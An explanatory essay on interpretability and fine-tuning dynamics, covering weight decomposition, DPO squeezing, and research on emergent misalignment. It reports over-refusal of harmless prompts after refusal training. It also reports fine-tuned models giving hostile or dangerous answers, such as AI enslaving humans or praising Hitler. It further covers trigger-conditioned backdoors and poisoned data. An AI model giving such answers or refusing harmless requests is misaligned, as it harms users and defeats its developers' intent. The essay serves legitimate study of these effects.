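One weight in the Python model matters at the words "import" and "from". A neuron in the same model responds to numbers in general, but it has separate input weights for numbers of one, two and three digits, which a description of the neuron alone would miss.

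The sparse models are clearly more readable, and the ranking of the four models stayed the same whichever language model wrote the rules. The percentages are less reliable, since changing the model that wrote them moved the results by up to 30 points. The rules can refer only to nearby tokens, so weights with more abstract roles count as failures. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, such as at the word "import", and not what the weight does there.

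Sparse training also makes models less capable, and it doesn't guarantee a correct reading. According to Turner and colleagues, the researcher who trained the simple-stories models found that small, readable circuits in sparse models can misrepresent how the model computes its answer. The princess example showed the same problem in a dense model.

### Whether the parts are found or imposed

VPD is built to produce parts that are few, simple and rarely used, so finding such parts doesn't prove that the network was organised that way. However, the number of parts in use stayed about the same when Bushnaq and colleagues provided half, twice or four times as many slots, which is some evidence that the network itself constrains the result. By contrast, methods that split activations into features tend to use up extra slots by dividing broad features into narrower ones.

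Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same model several times from different random starts and matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the average similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. This agreement is far above chance, but most subcomponents in one run have no close copy in another. Reordered or rescaled units could explain the differences between Network A and Network B, but they can't explain the differences between these runs, which all decompose the same network.

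Some of the disagreement between runs may be harmless. If a mechanism always uses two directions together, many pairs of rank-one matrices add up to it equally well, just as 10 is both 6 + 4 and 7 + 3. Grouping subcomponents that work together into larger components should then make the runs agree more closely. Grouping raised the similarity only to 0.32, though Bushnaq and colleagues had not tuned it carefully. They doubt that there is one correct decomposition and think a network may have a range of equally faithful ones.

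The number of parts also depends on which texts the researcher includes. The full decomposition of the four-layer model uses 1,708 subcomponents on the numpy and pandas lines, but Vigouroux and Sharkey needed only 77 when they decomposed the same model for those two lines alone. Parts that always work together on the chosen texts can merge into one. So it makes little sense to count the mechanisms a model uses for a task without specifying which other tasks the decomposition must distinguish it from.

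The method may also miss some mechanisms. It is designed to use as few parts as possible, so if a network has two mechanisms that can each produce an answer alone, it may leave one out. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy network with duplicate mechanisms, and their decomposition missed many of them. They found early signs of the same problem when they extracted the parts that a language model uses for CSS, the code that styles web pages. If someone tried to delete dangerous knowledge from a model but overlooked a second copy, the model would still have that knowledge.

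The network's weights and inputs rule out most ways of splitting it into parts, but more than one seems to remain, and the method's selection criteria determine which of those it produces. Researchers can directly test a claim about what happens when they remove or rewire a part, and the numpy swap passed such a test. That result doesn't show that the part is one of the network's own natural units.

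### What larger models would need

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model with 28 million parameters, about one 57,000th of the number in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Decomposing larger models will require a stronger adversary that uses less compute, a better network for estimating causal importance, and automatic analysis. A language model already labels the subcomponents, but people traced the princess circuit by hand. That circuit shows which parts influence which, but not the function by which they combine, so it can't be run as a program in place of the model. Researchers can check the parts of a toy network against mechanisms they already know, but they have no such reference for a large language model.

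Vigouroux and Sharkey used targeted decomposition to extract the CSS parts of the four-layer model with about 7% of the computation that the full decomposition took. The 1,638 subcomponents they found predicted CSS fairly well when run alone and did badly on other programming languages and on English. A researcher interested in one ability could start with this method, though the result depends on choosing texts that cover the whole ability.

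Decomposition could also help interpret training. A gradient update is a direction in the space of all weights, and so is each subcomponent. Bushnaq and colleagues propose describing an update in terms of the existing parts it strengthens, weakens or alters, and anything new it adds. They suggest doing the same with the total change from fine-tuning, but have not yet tried either.

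## One fine-tuning example: how it changes answers to other questions

Researchers can also predict how a gradient update will change a network's outputs without knowing what any part of the network does. The first-order rule does this for a network with a single output. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) extends the rule to language models, which output a probability for every token, and uses it to explain some odd results of fine-tuning.

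### The formula

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. Write z(x) for the logits in context x and π(x) for the probabilities. Suppose the model takes one step of plain gradient descent on context x, where the correct next token is y. The slope of the loss with respect to the logits is

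G(x, y) = π(x) − e_y

where e_y has a 1 for token y and a 0 for every other token. By the chain rule, the step changes the logits in another context x′ by about −η·K(x′, x)·G(x, y), where K(x′, x) = ∇z(x′)∇z(x)ᵀ.

A token's log-probability is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax total. When the logits move a little, that logarithm moves by the average of their changes, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. The matrix A(x′) = I − 1π(x′)ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones, subtracts this average from each logit's change. The result is Ren and Sutherland's formula:

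change in log π(x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

In his thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) calls G the prediction gap, K the similarity and A the normalization. G is large when the model is badly wrong about the training example, and it shrinks as the model learns. K is the tangent kernel with one entry for each pair of tokens, and it determines how much of the correction reaches x′. A accounts for the fact that probabilities must add up to 1, so one token's probability can rise only if others fall.

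Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 in context x, and the third is correct. Then G is (0.80, 0.15, −0.95). In context x′ their probabilities are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. If K is half the identity matrix and the learning rate is 0.1, the logits in x′ change by −0.04, −0.0075 and 0.0475. The average of these changes, weighted by the probabilities in x′, is about −0.013, and subtracting it gives log-probability changes of −0.027, 0.005 and 0.060. The third token's probability in x′ rises from 0.20 to about 0.212, whether or not it is the right answer there. The second token's probability also rises slightly, although its logit falls, because the average logit falls further.

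For a whole answer, the formula adds up the effects of all the tokens in that answer. Each token's context includes the prompt and the part of the answer before it, so x and x′ can also be the same question with two different answers.

### When the formula fails

The formula leaves out terms of order η², so it is reliable only for small steps. Like the first-order rule, it needs adjusting for Adam.

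Adding up the effects of many steps is harder, because K changes as the weights change. Ren and Sutherland think a constant K is too strong an assumption for fine-tuning language models, so they assume only that the relative influence of one example on the others stays roughly stable.

They checked this directly on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The size of K changed a lot over 1,000 passes through the data, but after about 50 passes the ranking of which digits influenced each other most was fairly stable. Fours and nines influenced each other strongly, so training on a 4 also made the network more likely to label a 9 as a 4. Calculating K for language models would have taken too much computation, so they tracked a lower bound on its size, estimated from the observed changes in log-probability. This bound was also fairly steady, but that is weaker evidence because K can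 change without changing the bound.

### Training on good answers

Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. Each training run used 5,000 examples from one of two preference datasets, in which each prompt comes with a preferred answer and a rejected one. For 500 of the prompts they also prepared other responses, and every 25 updates they measured the probability the model assigned to each one. The table shows how these probabilities changed during supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers.

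| Response to a training question | Log-probability during training |
|---|---|
| Its preferred answer | rises throughout |
| The preferred answer to a different training question | rises throughout, but more slowly |
| Its rejected answer, or a rephrasing of the preferred one | rises slightly, then falls |
| The preferred answer to a question outside the training set | rises slightly, then falls |
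| Random or shuffled words | falls throughout |

The rejected answers became more probable at first, even though the model never trained on them. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to similarity between the responses, which are all ordinary English, so K passes some of the preferred answers' gain on to the rejected ones. As the model learns the preferred answers, G shrinks and this indirect gain fades, while the preferred answers keep taking probability from everything else. Random words get almost no indirect gain, so their probability only falls.

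Training on the answer to one question makes that answer more probable as a response to an unrelated question, as the second row of the table shows. The model's response to the second question may therefore include phrases or facts from the first answer, which may help explain some hallucinations. Ren and Sutherland offer this as a hypothesis. They measured the probabilities of fixed responses and did not count how often the models gave answers that belonged to other questions. A complete answer is very improbable both before and after training. In one run, the average log-probability of the preferred answers rose from −130 to −90.

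Responses can also be similar in the sense of K without being similar in meaning. Training on one response written by ChatGPT raised the probability of other ChatGPT responses, no matter how different their content was, perhaps because they share phrases that ChatGPT uses often.

### Why penalizing a bad answer can hurt a good one

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one than it was in a copy of the model from before DPO. Each update combines a fine-tuning step towards the chosen answer with a step away from the rejected one. Both steps are multiplied by the same factor, which shrinks as the loss on that pair falls.

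In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, the gap between chosen and rejected answers kept growing even as both, along with all the other prepared responses, became less probable. Since probabilities add up to 1, responses outside the prepared set must have become more probable. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) warns that the gap alone is therefore a misleading measure of progress.

Ren and Sutherland attributed the gain to what they call the squeezing effect. In the earlier example with token probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, penalizing the third token with a step of size 1 on the logits changes them by 0.80, 0.15 and −0.95. The second token's logit rises, but the first's rises much more, so the second token loses over a third of its probability after the softmax, even though only the third was penalized.

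| Penalized token | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the step) | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Third | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| First | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

Penalizing the most probable token instead spreads its probability over both of the others. The harm therefore comes mainly from penalizing a token that was already unlikely. For a simple softmax classifier, Ren and Sutherland prove that the penalized option's probability always falls and that the most probable of the other options always gains probability. How the rest change depends on the starting probabilities, but they tend to lose more when one option is more dominant.

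The first-order formula is also inaccurate for a step this large. When the third token is penalized, it predicts probabilities of about 0.96, 0.09 and 0.01. It correctly predicts whether each probability rises or falls, but the three add up to 1.07 instead of 1. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) attributes squeezing to curvature, which a first-order formula ignores. In the paper's analysis, negative updates make the prediction gap grow rapidly in directions where the loss curves sharply, and an optimizer that avoids sharp curvature suppresses this growth.

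In the language models, the missing probability went to the tokens the model rated most likely, as the theory predicts. Ren and Sutherland went through the chosen answer token by token and recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at each position. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, faster than the log-probability of the preferred answers rose in supervised fine-tuning. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and the concentration of probability on them may be why models sometimes repeat themselves after long DPO training.

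The theory also suggests an odd remedy, which is to train on the rejected answers first so that they are no longer unlikely when DPO penalizes them. Ren and Sutherland tried this with the larger Qwen1.5 model. Before DPO, its responses won about 47% of comparisons against those of a model trained in the usual way. After four passes of DPO, they won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. Other probabilities also fell more slowly, as the theory predicts, although the extra training may have helped in other ways.

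Squeezing is weaker when the chosen and rejected answers share a context, as they do at their first token, because the two halves of the DPO update partly cancel. In the three-token example, a step of size 1 that rewards the second token and penalizes the third adds 1 to the second token's logit and subtracts 1 from the third's, which raises the second token's probability from 0.15 to 0.33. Once the answers diverge, their contexts differ too, and the amount of cancellation depends on how similar those contexts are under K.

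### The same effect in reinforcement learning

DPO often uses answers that the model didn't write and to which it may assign very low probability. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, so the ones it is penalized for are usually more probable and squeezing should be milder. Squeezing still occurs because these answers can contain unlikely tokens. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that when an update penalizes a token, the logit of every alternative rises in proportion to that alternative's current probability. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that this leaves too little probability for valid but less common ways of reasoning, since the dominant one gets most of the increase. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole sequences.

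Training can also make correct answers less probable. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model writes several answers to each question, and the update favours those that score above the group's average over those below it. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found that correct answers often became only slightly more probable, or even less probable, after such training. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) studies models that use search tools and derives two conditions that make this worse: the wrong answers are improbable, which makes G larger, or they closely resemble the correct ones, which makes K larger.

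Rewards can also concentrate probability without any penalties. A model multiplies the activations of its last layer, called features, by an output matrix to compute its logits. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) splits K into a part from updating this matrix and a part from changing the features. The first part is the inner product of the features in the two contexts. If it is positive, rewarding a token in one context raises that token's logit more than any other in the second context, even if the token makes no sense there.

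The features do tend to point in similar directions. Tomihari found an average cosine similarity between samples of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. When GRPO trained the Pythia model, its probabilities for the first token of a response became more concentrated with every pass, and its responses became more alike. The trained model's advantage over the original also narrowed when both could pick the best of several attempts, so part of the gain came from concentrating on good answers the original could already produce. Tomihari's proof covers only the first part of K, and the second part can distinguish between contexts more finely.

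### Refusing harmless questions

When developers train models to refuse harmful requests, spillover makes the models also start refusing harmless ones that sound similar, such as "How to kill a python process". In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Refusals of harmful prompts and of similar-sounding harmless ones rose together. Lu and colleagues estimated K between the two kinds of prompt for the first token of the response, and it was high throughout training.

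They then tested whether this similarity caused the unwanted refusals. Before the refusal training, they trained the lower layers to give the two kinds of prompt different activations, which reduced K between them. For comparison, they instead added harmless-sounding prompts with helpful answers to the ordinary fine-tuning data. The table gives the percentage of harmless-sounding prompts each model answered on OR-Bench, a test set not used in training, followed by the percentage of safe responses to harmful prompts.

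| Model | Refusal training only | With harmless prompts added | With the two kinds separated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72 answered, 72 safe | 69 answered, 77 safe | 83 answered, 81 safe |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34 answered, 95 safe | 53 answered, 95 safe | 71 answered, 94 safe |
| Llama-3-8B | 59 answered, 93 safe | 59 answered, 91 safe | 85 answered, 91 safe |

Separating the prompts' activations worked better on this test than adding harmless examples, and it reduced safety only slightly. This result is stronger evidence than the correlation alone, because Lu and colleagues changed K and the spillover changed as the formula predicts. Separating the activations also affected other abilities, so the test isn't perfectly clean. For example, Llama-3-8B's score on a science quiz fell from 45% to 39%.

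### Is a trained network a sum of its examples?

If each step's effect on an output is proportional to a kernel, one can add up all the steps. For a network with one output and a squared loss, the first-order rule gives

final output at x′ ≈ initial output at x′ − sum over steps of η × error on xᵢ × Kₜ(x′, xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the example used at step t and Kₜ is the kernel at that moment. In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, Pedro Domingos (2020) showed that such a sum becomes exact as the steps become infinitely small. A kernel machine is an older type of model that keeps its training examples and answers a new question with a weighted sum of similarities to them. Domingos called the tangent kernel added up over the whole of training the path kernel, and concluded that a network's weights are in effect a superposition of its training examples.

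The sum is correct, but it explains less than the comparison suggests. In an ordinary kernel machine, each example has one fixed weight for all questions, whereas in Domingos's formula the weight also depends on x′, as he acknowledges. The kernel also depends on what the network has learned so far. In the one-unit network, for example, the kernel u² + v² is 2 when u and v are both 1 and 8 after training has raised both to 2, so an error of the same size then moves the output four times as far. One example's apparent contribution therefore depends partly on how other examples changed the network's weights.

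The sum doesn't show which method a network uses to reach its answers. For the modular-addition network, a formula of this kind, with an extra term for weight decay, describes the network both when it had only memorized its training pairs and after it had learned to add by rotation.

An example's share of the sum also doesn't measure how the output would differ without that example. Suppose the two-weight network starts at (0.5, 0.5) and we train it for one step on (1, 1) with target 2, then one on (1, 0) with target 0, both at a learning rate of 0.1. Its output on (1, −1) goes from 0 to −0.06. The first example's share is zero, because (1, 1) is perpendicular to (1, −1). But if we leave that example out, the final output is −0.05. The first step had increased the error on (1, 0), which made the second step larger. This happens even though the kernel in this network never changes.

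TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, measures influence in roughly this way, by adding up gradient inner products taken at several points in training. Ren and Sutherland mention that later researchers have used it to find the most influential examples for instruction fine-tuning. It can help with choosing data, but the two-step example shows why its scores may not match the effect of removing an example.

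### Predicting what retraining would do

Influence functions estimate that effect directly. Statisticians developed them for simpler models, and Koh and Liang (2017) applied them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. If training has reached a minimum of the average loss over n examples, removing example i changes the output at x′ by approximately

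(1/n) × ∇f(x′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇Lᵢ

Here ∇Lᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. H measures how sharply the average training loss curves upward as the weights move in each direction. Its inverse has a similar effect to C⁻¹ in a ROME edit, which reduces the change along directions that other inputs use.

Suppose a model has one weight w and its loss on each example is ½(w − t)², with targets t of 1, 2 and 6. Training sets w to the average target, 3. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the last example is 3 − 6 = −3, so the formula predicts that removing it will change w by −3/3 = −1, to 2. Retraining on the other two examples gives 1.5. The estimate is poor because removing one example out of three is a large change. With a thousand examples, the predicted change would be 0.1% too small.

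In neural networks, training rarely stops exactly at a minimum. H may also have no inverse, because some changes to the weights, such as moving from (2, 3) to (1, 6) in the one-unit network, leave the function the same. Researchers usually add a small constant to the diagonal of H to make it invertible.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) found that influence-function estimates often match retraining poorly in neural networks. They are much better at predicting how the trained network would change if it were adjusted to fit one example less well while keeping its predictions and weights close to their current values. This makes them more useful for studying how a trained model depends on an example than for predicting the result of retraining without it.

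Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) predicted the results of retraining much more accurately with a method called MAGIC. It differentiates through the entire training run to find how the final output depends on the weight given to each example, so it doesn't have to assume that training has reached a minimum. Its predictions closely matched actual retraining when a small fraction of the data was removed. MAGIC accounts for changes in the kernel and for the effects of examples on one another, but it is still a first-order estimate in the weights of the examples, so its predictions become less accurate as more data are removed. It also applies to only one run, with a fixed random seed and order of examples, and each output needs its own pass back through training.

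## Training on bad advice: why a narrow lesson changes behaviour broadly

Training a model to refuse harmful requests also made it refuse harmless ones that sounded similar. Fine-tuning can even change a model's behaviour on subjects with no obvious connection to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They named this effect emergent misalignment. Researchers call a model misaligned when its behaviour is hostile to people or contrary to what its developers intended.

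### The insecure-code experiment

The training data consisted of 6,000 simple programming requests, each with an answer that contained a vulnerability that the data never mentioned. After training, the model sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans when asked about humans and AI, and sometimes suggested something dangerous, such as taking expired medication, when a user complained of boredom. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

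The researchers had picked the eight questions in that set because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026).

Evans (2025), one of the original researchers, described several comparisons in a talk that was also called *Emergent Misalignment*:

| Fine-tuning data | Answers to unrelated questions |
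|---|---|
| Secure code for the same requests | Not misaligned |
| The same insecure code, but users ask for it and give a good reason | Almost never misaligned |
| Answers that comply with harmful requests | Almost never misaligned |
| Insecure code only when the request contains a trigger | Misaligned only with the trigger |
| Number lists with entries such as 666 and 911 | Misaligned when the question's format resembles the training prompts |

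A model trained on exactly the same answers as before did not become misaligned when the users in the training data had asked for insecure code. Bad code in the answers is therefore not enough to cause the effect. The training also had not simply removed GPT-4o's safeguards, since the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests. The variety of the data mattered too, since models trained on only 500 different examples showed little misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*.

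Before publishing, the researchers gave colleagues in the field a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans, according to the researchers' account quoted by Boing Boing (2025). This suggests that experts would not have predicted the effect, although the survey did not ask for forecasts.

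The effect does not appear in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each. Only two became misaligned both times, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a fall in alignment in all four large model families tested, which is consistent with the effect being more common in large models.

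Researchers also disagree about when the effect appears during training. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, the models learned most of the coding task first, and stopping before any significant misalignment preserved an average of 93% of what they had learned. Evans found that insecure code and misaligned answers became more likely together, and that a difference from the secure-code model was visible very early. The two findings may be compatible, because Evans tracked the probabilities of particular answers, which can start to change long before sampled answers differ significantly. Early stopping worked much less well for bad medical advice. All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on it became misaligned on their test, and none learned 90% of the task before this happened. However, their test includes questions about harm and safety, so it overlaps with the subject of the training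 data.

### A rank-one change is enough

Training on insecure code also makes models less coherent, which makes the effect harder to study. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) instead used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that 99% of the resulting models' answers were coherent, compared with 67% with insecure code. The effect appeared in models with only 0.5 billion parameters, whereas earlier work had used 32 billion. Quanta Magazine reports that 40% of the answers were malicious.

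A single rank-one LoRA adapter can also produce the effect. Such an adapter always changes a matrix's output along the same direction, and the input affects only the size and sign of the change. If the size and sign are similar for most texts, the adapter does nearly the same thing as a steering vector.

A rank-one adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 8,192 adjustable numbers. These are too few to store separate bad answers about medicine, money and history, and a single output direction could not express them anyway. The original weights must therefore already contain most of what is needed to produce harmful answers, and the adapter makes the model use it more. Turner, Soligo and colleagues found that the adapter learned the necessary directions during a fairly abrupt stage of training.

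### Narrow and general solutions

Training a model to give bad medical advice normally changes its behaviour in other areas too, although in principle it could learn to give the bad advice without those changes. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues investigated why by forcing models to learn only the narrow lesson and comparing them with models fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

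The early experiments used 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. Models still became broadly misaligned when good advice on other subjects was mixed in so that only a sixth of the data was bad advice. Reducing the bad advice to a twelfth of the data removed the broad misalignment, but the models then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time, so they had hardly learned the task.

What worked was a direct penalty on changes in other subjects:

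total loss = loss on the bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence from the original model on other subjects

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. To calculate the KL divergence, they had GPT-4o rewrite the medical examples as similar ones in fields such as finance, then compared the original and fine-tuned models' predictions on the rewritten examples. They trained three pairs of narrow and general solutions, one pair each with a steering vector, a rank-one adapter and a rank-32 adapter, all at layer 24 of a 48-layer model.

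| | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice on medical questions | about 60% | up to 65% |
| Misaligned answers to general questions | about 40% | 0% |
| Training loss at the best scale | lower | higher |
| Size of the change at the best scale | usually smaller | usually larger |
| Rise in training loss when noise is added | slower | faster |

The narrow solution therefore exists, and it teaches the medical task at least as well if one counts bad answers. But it is worse by two other measures. A solution is efficient if it achieves a low training loss with a small change to the parameters. To measure this, they multiplied each learned change by a range of factors and recorded the loss at each size. A solution is stable if small disturbances do little damage. For this they replaced the learned change x with

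x′ = √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y

where y is random noise perpendicular to x and ε sets how much of it to mix in. They also took models that had learned the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training. The models went back to the general solution.

The two-weight network shows how a general solution can win on both measures. Let its output stand for the tendency to give bad advice. The first input is a feature that is active for all advice, and the second is a weaker feature that is active only for medical advice. A medical question is then (1, 0.5), and any other question is (1, 0). Both of the following settings give an output of 1 on medical questions:

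| | General | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (0.8, 0.4) | (0, 2) |
| Output on a medical question | 1 | 1 |
| Output on any other question | 0.8 | 0 |
| Length of the weight vector | 0.89 | 2 |
| Medical output with ε = 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.795 or 1.195 |

Here the noise y has the same length as the weights. If the weights start at zero, every gradient step on medical questions adds a multiple of (1, 0.5) to them, so plain gradient descent ends at the general setting. It reaches the narrow setting only if training also holds the output on other questions at zero. Suppose that constraint is then removed. If the loss never reaches zero, as with a next-token loss, each further step again adds a multiple of (1, 0.5) and raises the output on other questions.

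This example assumes that the feature for all advice is stronger than the medical one. Soligo and colleagues found something similar in real models, where different harmful datasets led to the same direction for general misalignment. That direction also influenced predictions on ordinary pretraining text more than the narrow one did. They do not explain why pretraining produces such an efficient representation of misalignment.

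The example also doesn't explain why the general solution had a lower loss, since both of its settings fit the medical questions perfectly. One suggestion is that the narrow solution has to recognise medical questions and sometimes misses one. Suppose a general solution gives every bad answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69. A narrow solution that gives nine out of ten bad answers a probability of 60%, and the tenth 0.1%, has a higher average probability but also a higher loss, 1.15. This explanation requires models to miss some medical questions, but they usually recognise them easily.

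When the penalty was weak, some models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions but became broadly misaligned when the experimenters scaled up the learned weight change. These models had learned the general direction, but too weakly for it to show in their answers before scaling. Scaling distinguished them from models with the narrow solution, which no number of ordinary test questions would have done reliably.

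### Training loss, prior activations and data

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach a less harmful solution without a penalty. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. None made much difference. In tests with at least 200 questions, the best alignment score at an equal or lower training loss was only about 2 to 5 points higher on a 100-point scale. In most of their experiments across models and datasets, lower training loss went with more misalignment.

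Some questions get many more harmful answers than others after the same fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues could partly predict which questions these would be from the activations the questions produced before fine-tuning. Those activations explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores. The training data also affected the pattern.

Fine-tuning shifted the activations on both training prompts and test questions. A combination of 128 directions taken from the shifts on training prompts reproduced the shift on a typical test question with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9. Test questions whose activations before fine-tuning overlapped more with those of the training prompts also shifted more like them. Overlap with random directions predicted almost nothing. We would expect this from the first-order rule, in which an update spreads according to similarity, although overlap between activations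 is only one component of the tangent kernel.

### Traces on unrelated text

If fine-tuning adds nearly the same thing to the activations whatever the input, the addition should also appear on text unrelated to the training subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 33 fine-tuned models. The researchers ran each model and the original it was fine-tuned from on 10,000 samples of web text, and averaged the difference between the two models' activations on the first five tokens. They then translated the average difference into words. Separately, they amplified it and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations as the model generated text.

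For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". Adding the amplified difference caused a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist to produce text about high-growth stocks. Minder and colleagues gave such results to a language-model agent that knew nothing about the training data. The agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the model pairs when allowed five queries to each pair. An agent without the activation results did so for 39% when allowed 50 queries.

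The researchers attribute the traces to overfitting. When every training example has the same subject, a model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. In three models trained on false facts, they replaced the activations along the trace direction with the original model's values. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three, and the loss on ordinary text fell in two. Mixing in a tenth as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data greatly weakened the traces, and larger amounts nearly removed them, though mixing also made some models learn the false facts less well. Only six of the 33 models were misaligned, however, and the agent reliably recognised harmful training data or strange behaviour from the activation results alone in just three of them.

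### How broad is the misalignment?

The words that Minder and colleagues recovered from the financial model are about finance and do not suggest malice. A model that brings up stocks everywhere may score badly on a general question without being hostile to anyone. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a report on a student project at Georgia Tech, argues that standard tests count too many such answers as emergent misalignment. Risky financial advice is expected when the user asks about money, and unsurprising when the question leaves room for it, such as "What is your wish?". On this view, the effect is emergent only if the model takes on a generally harmful outlook, for example by expressing hostility to humans.

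The students fine-tuned a small Qwen model on ordinary datasets, including fiction and customer support, and the standard grader reported misalignment after training on several of them. Much of this came from answers that drifted into a story, were written in database code or were simply wrong. When the students described the training data to the grader and told it to look only for a generally harmful outlook, the reported rates of misalignment fell.

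Jan Betley replied that he had revised the original grading instructions many times and checked by hand that they worked for GPT-4o. The instructions already had a separate category for irrelevant code, for example. He agreed that overcounting matters a lot when comparing how strongly different models show the effect, but thought it mattered less for showing that the effect exists, since a few unmistakable answers are enough for that. That seems right, and it makes the 40% rate for advice-trained models less comparable with the 20% for insecure code, because financial or medical advice fits more easily than code into answers to general questions.

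### Changing what the same answers teach

Training on insecure code was harmless when users had asked for it, which suggests a way to prevent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) leaves the training answers unchanged, adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, and removes that instruction when testing the model.

The simplest dataset contained maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and GPT-4.1 learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English, still often in capitals. Models trained on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" learned to write such code but almost never became broadly misaligned. The meaning of the instruction matters. An instruction describing a model whose code often contains subtle errors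 also worked, but a version that mentioned writing code for users but not the errors did not.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. In Ren and Sutherland's formula, the instruction reduces the prediction gap. If a token has a probability of 1% without the instruction and 60% with it, the push on that token's logit falls from 0.99 to 0.40. A concurrent paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), supports this explanation. It found that how strongly an instruction brings out a trait before training predicts the instruction's effect during training. As further support, Tan and colleagues taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish, and the instruction "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A matching instruction about Alice, who wrote in capitals, worked less well.

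But some prompts can still bring out misaligned answers. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 models trained on the dataset in which users ask for insecure code. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the question came with a note about preparing materials for a class, similar to the training prompts. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note. In models inoculated with the "malicious, evil" instruction, even "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" could bring out misaligned answers.

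The effect of bad examples also depends on the other examples in the training set. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, trained a model on examples of cheating at coding tests, with an instruction that made passing the test the only goal. Under that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, similar to a model without this training. When they added clean examples with an ordinary instruction, so that only a fifth of the data showed cheating, the rate under the original instruction rose to 16%. They explain this with a simple regression model, in which training tends to link the cheating to the task if the task and the instruction always appear together. Clean examples of the task rule out that link, so training links the cheating to the instruction instead.

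### What the weights add to the idea of a bad character

Many people would say that the model has taken on a bad character, an idea that Anthropic researchers have since generalised as the persona selection model. Betley and colleagues found support for this when they also fine-tuned base models, which have had no chat training, on insecure code. When the training text labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", 58% of answers were misaligned, compared with 5.6% when the labels were "User_1" and "User_2". The change therefore seems tied to the Assistant character as well as to the code.

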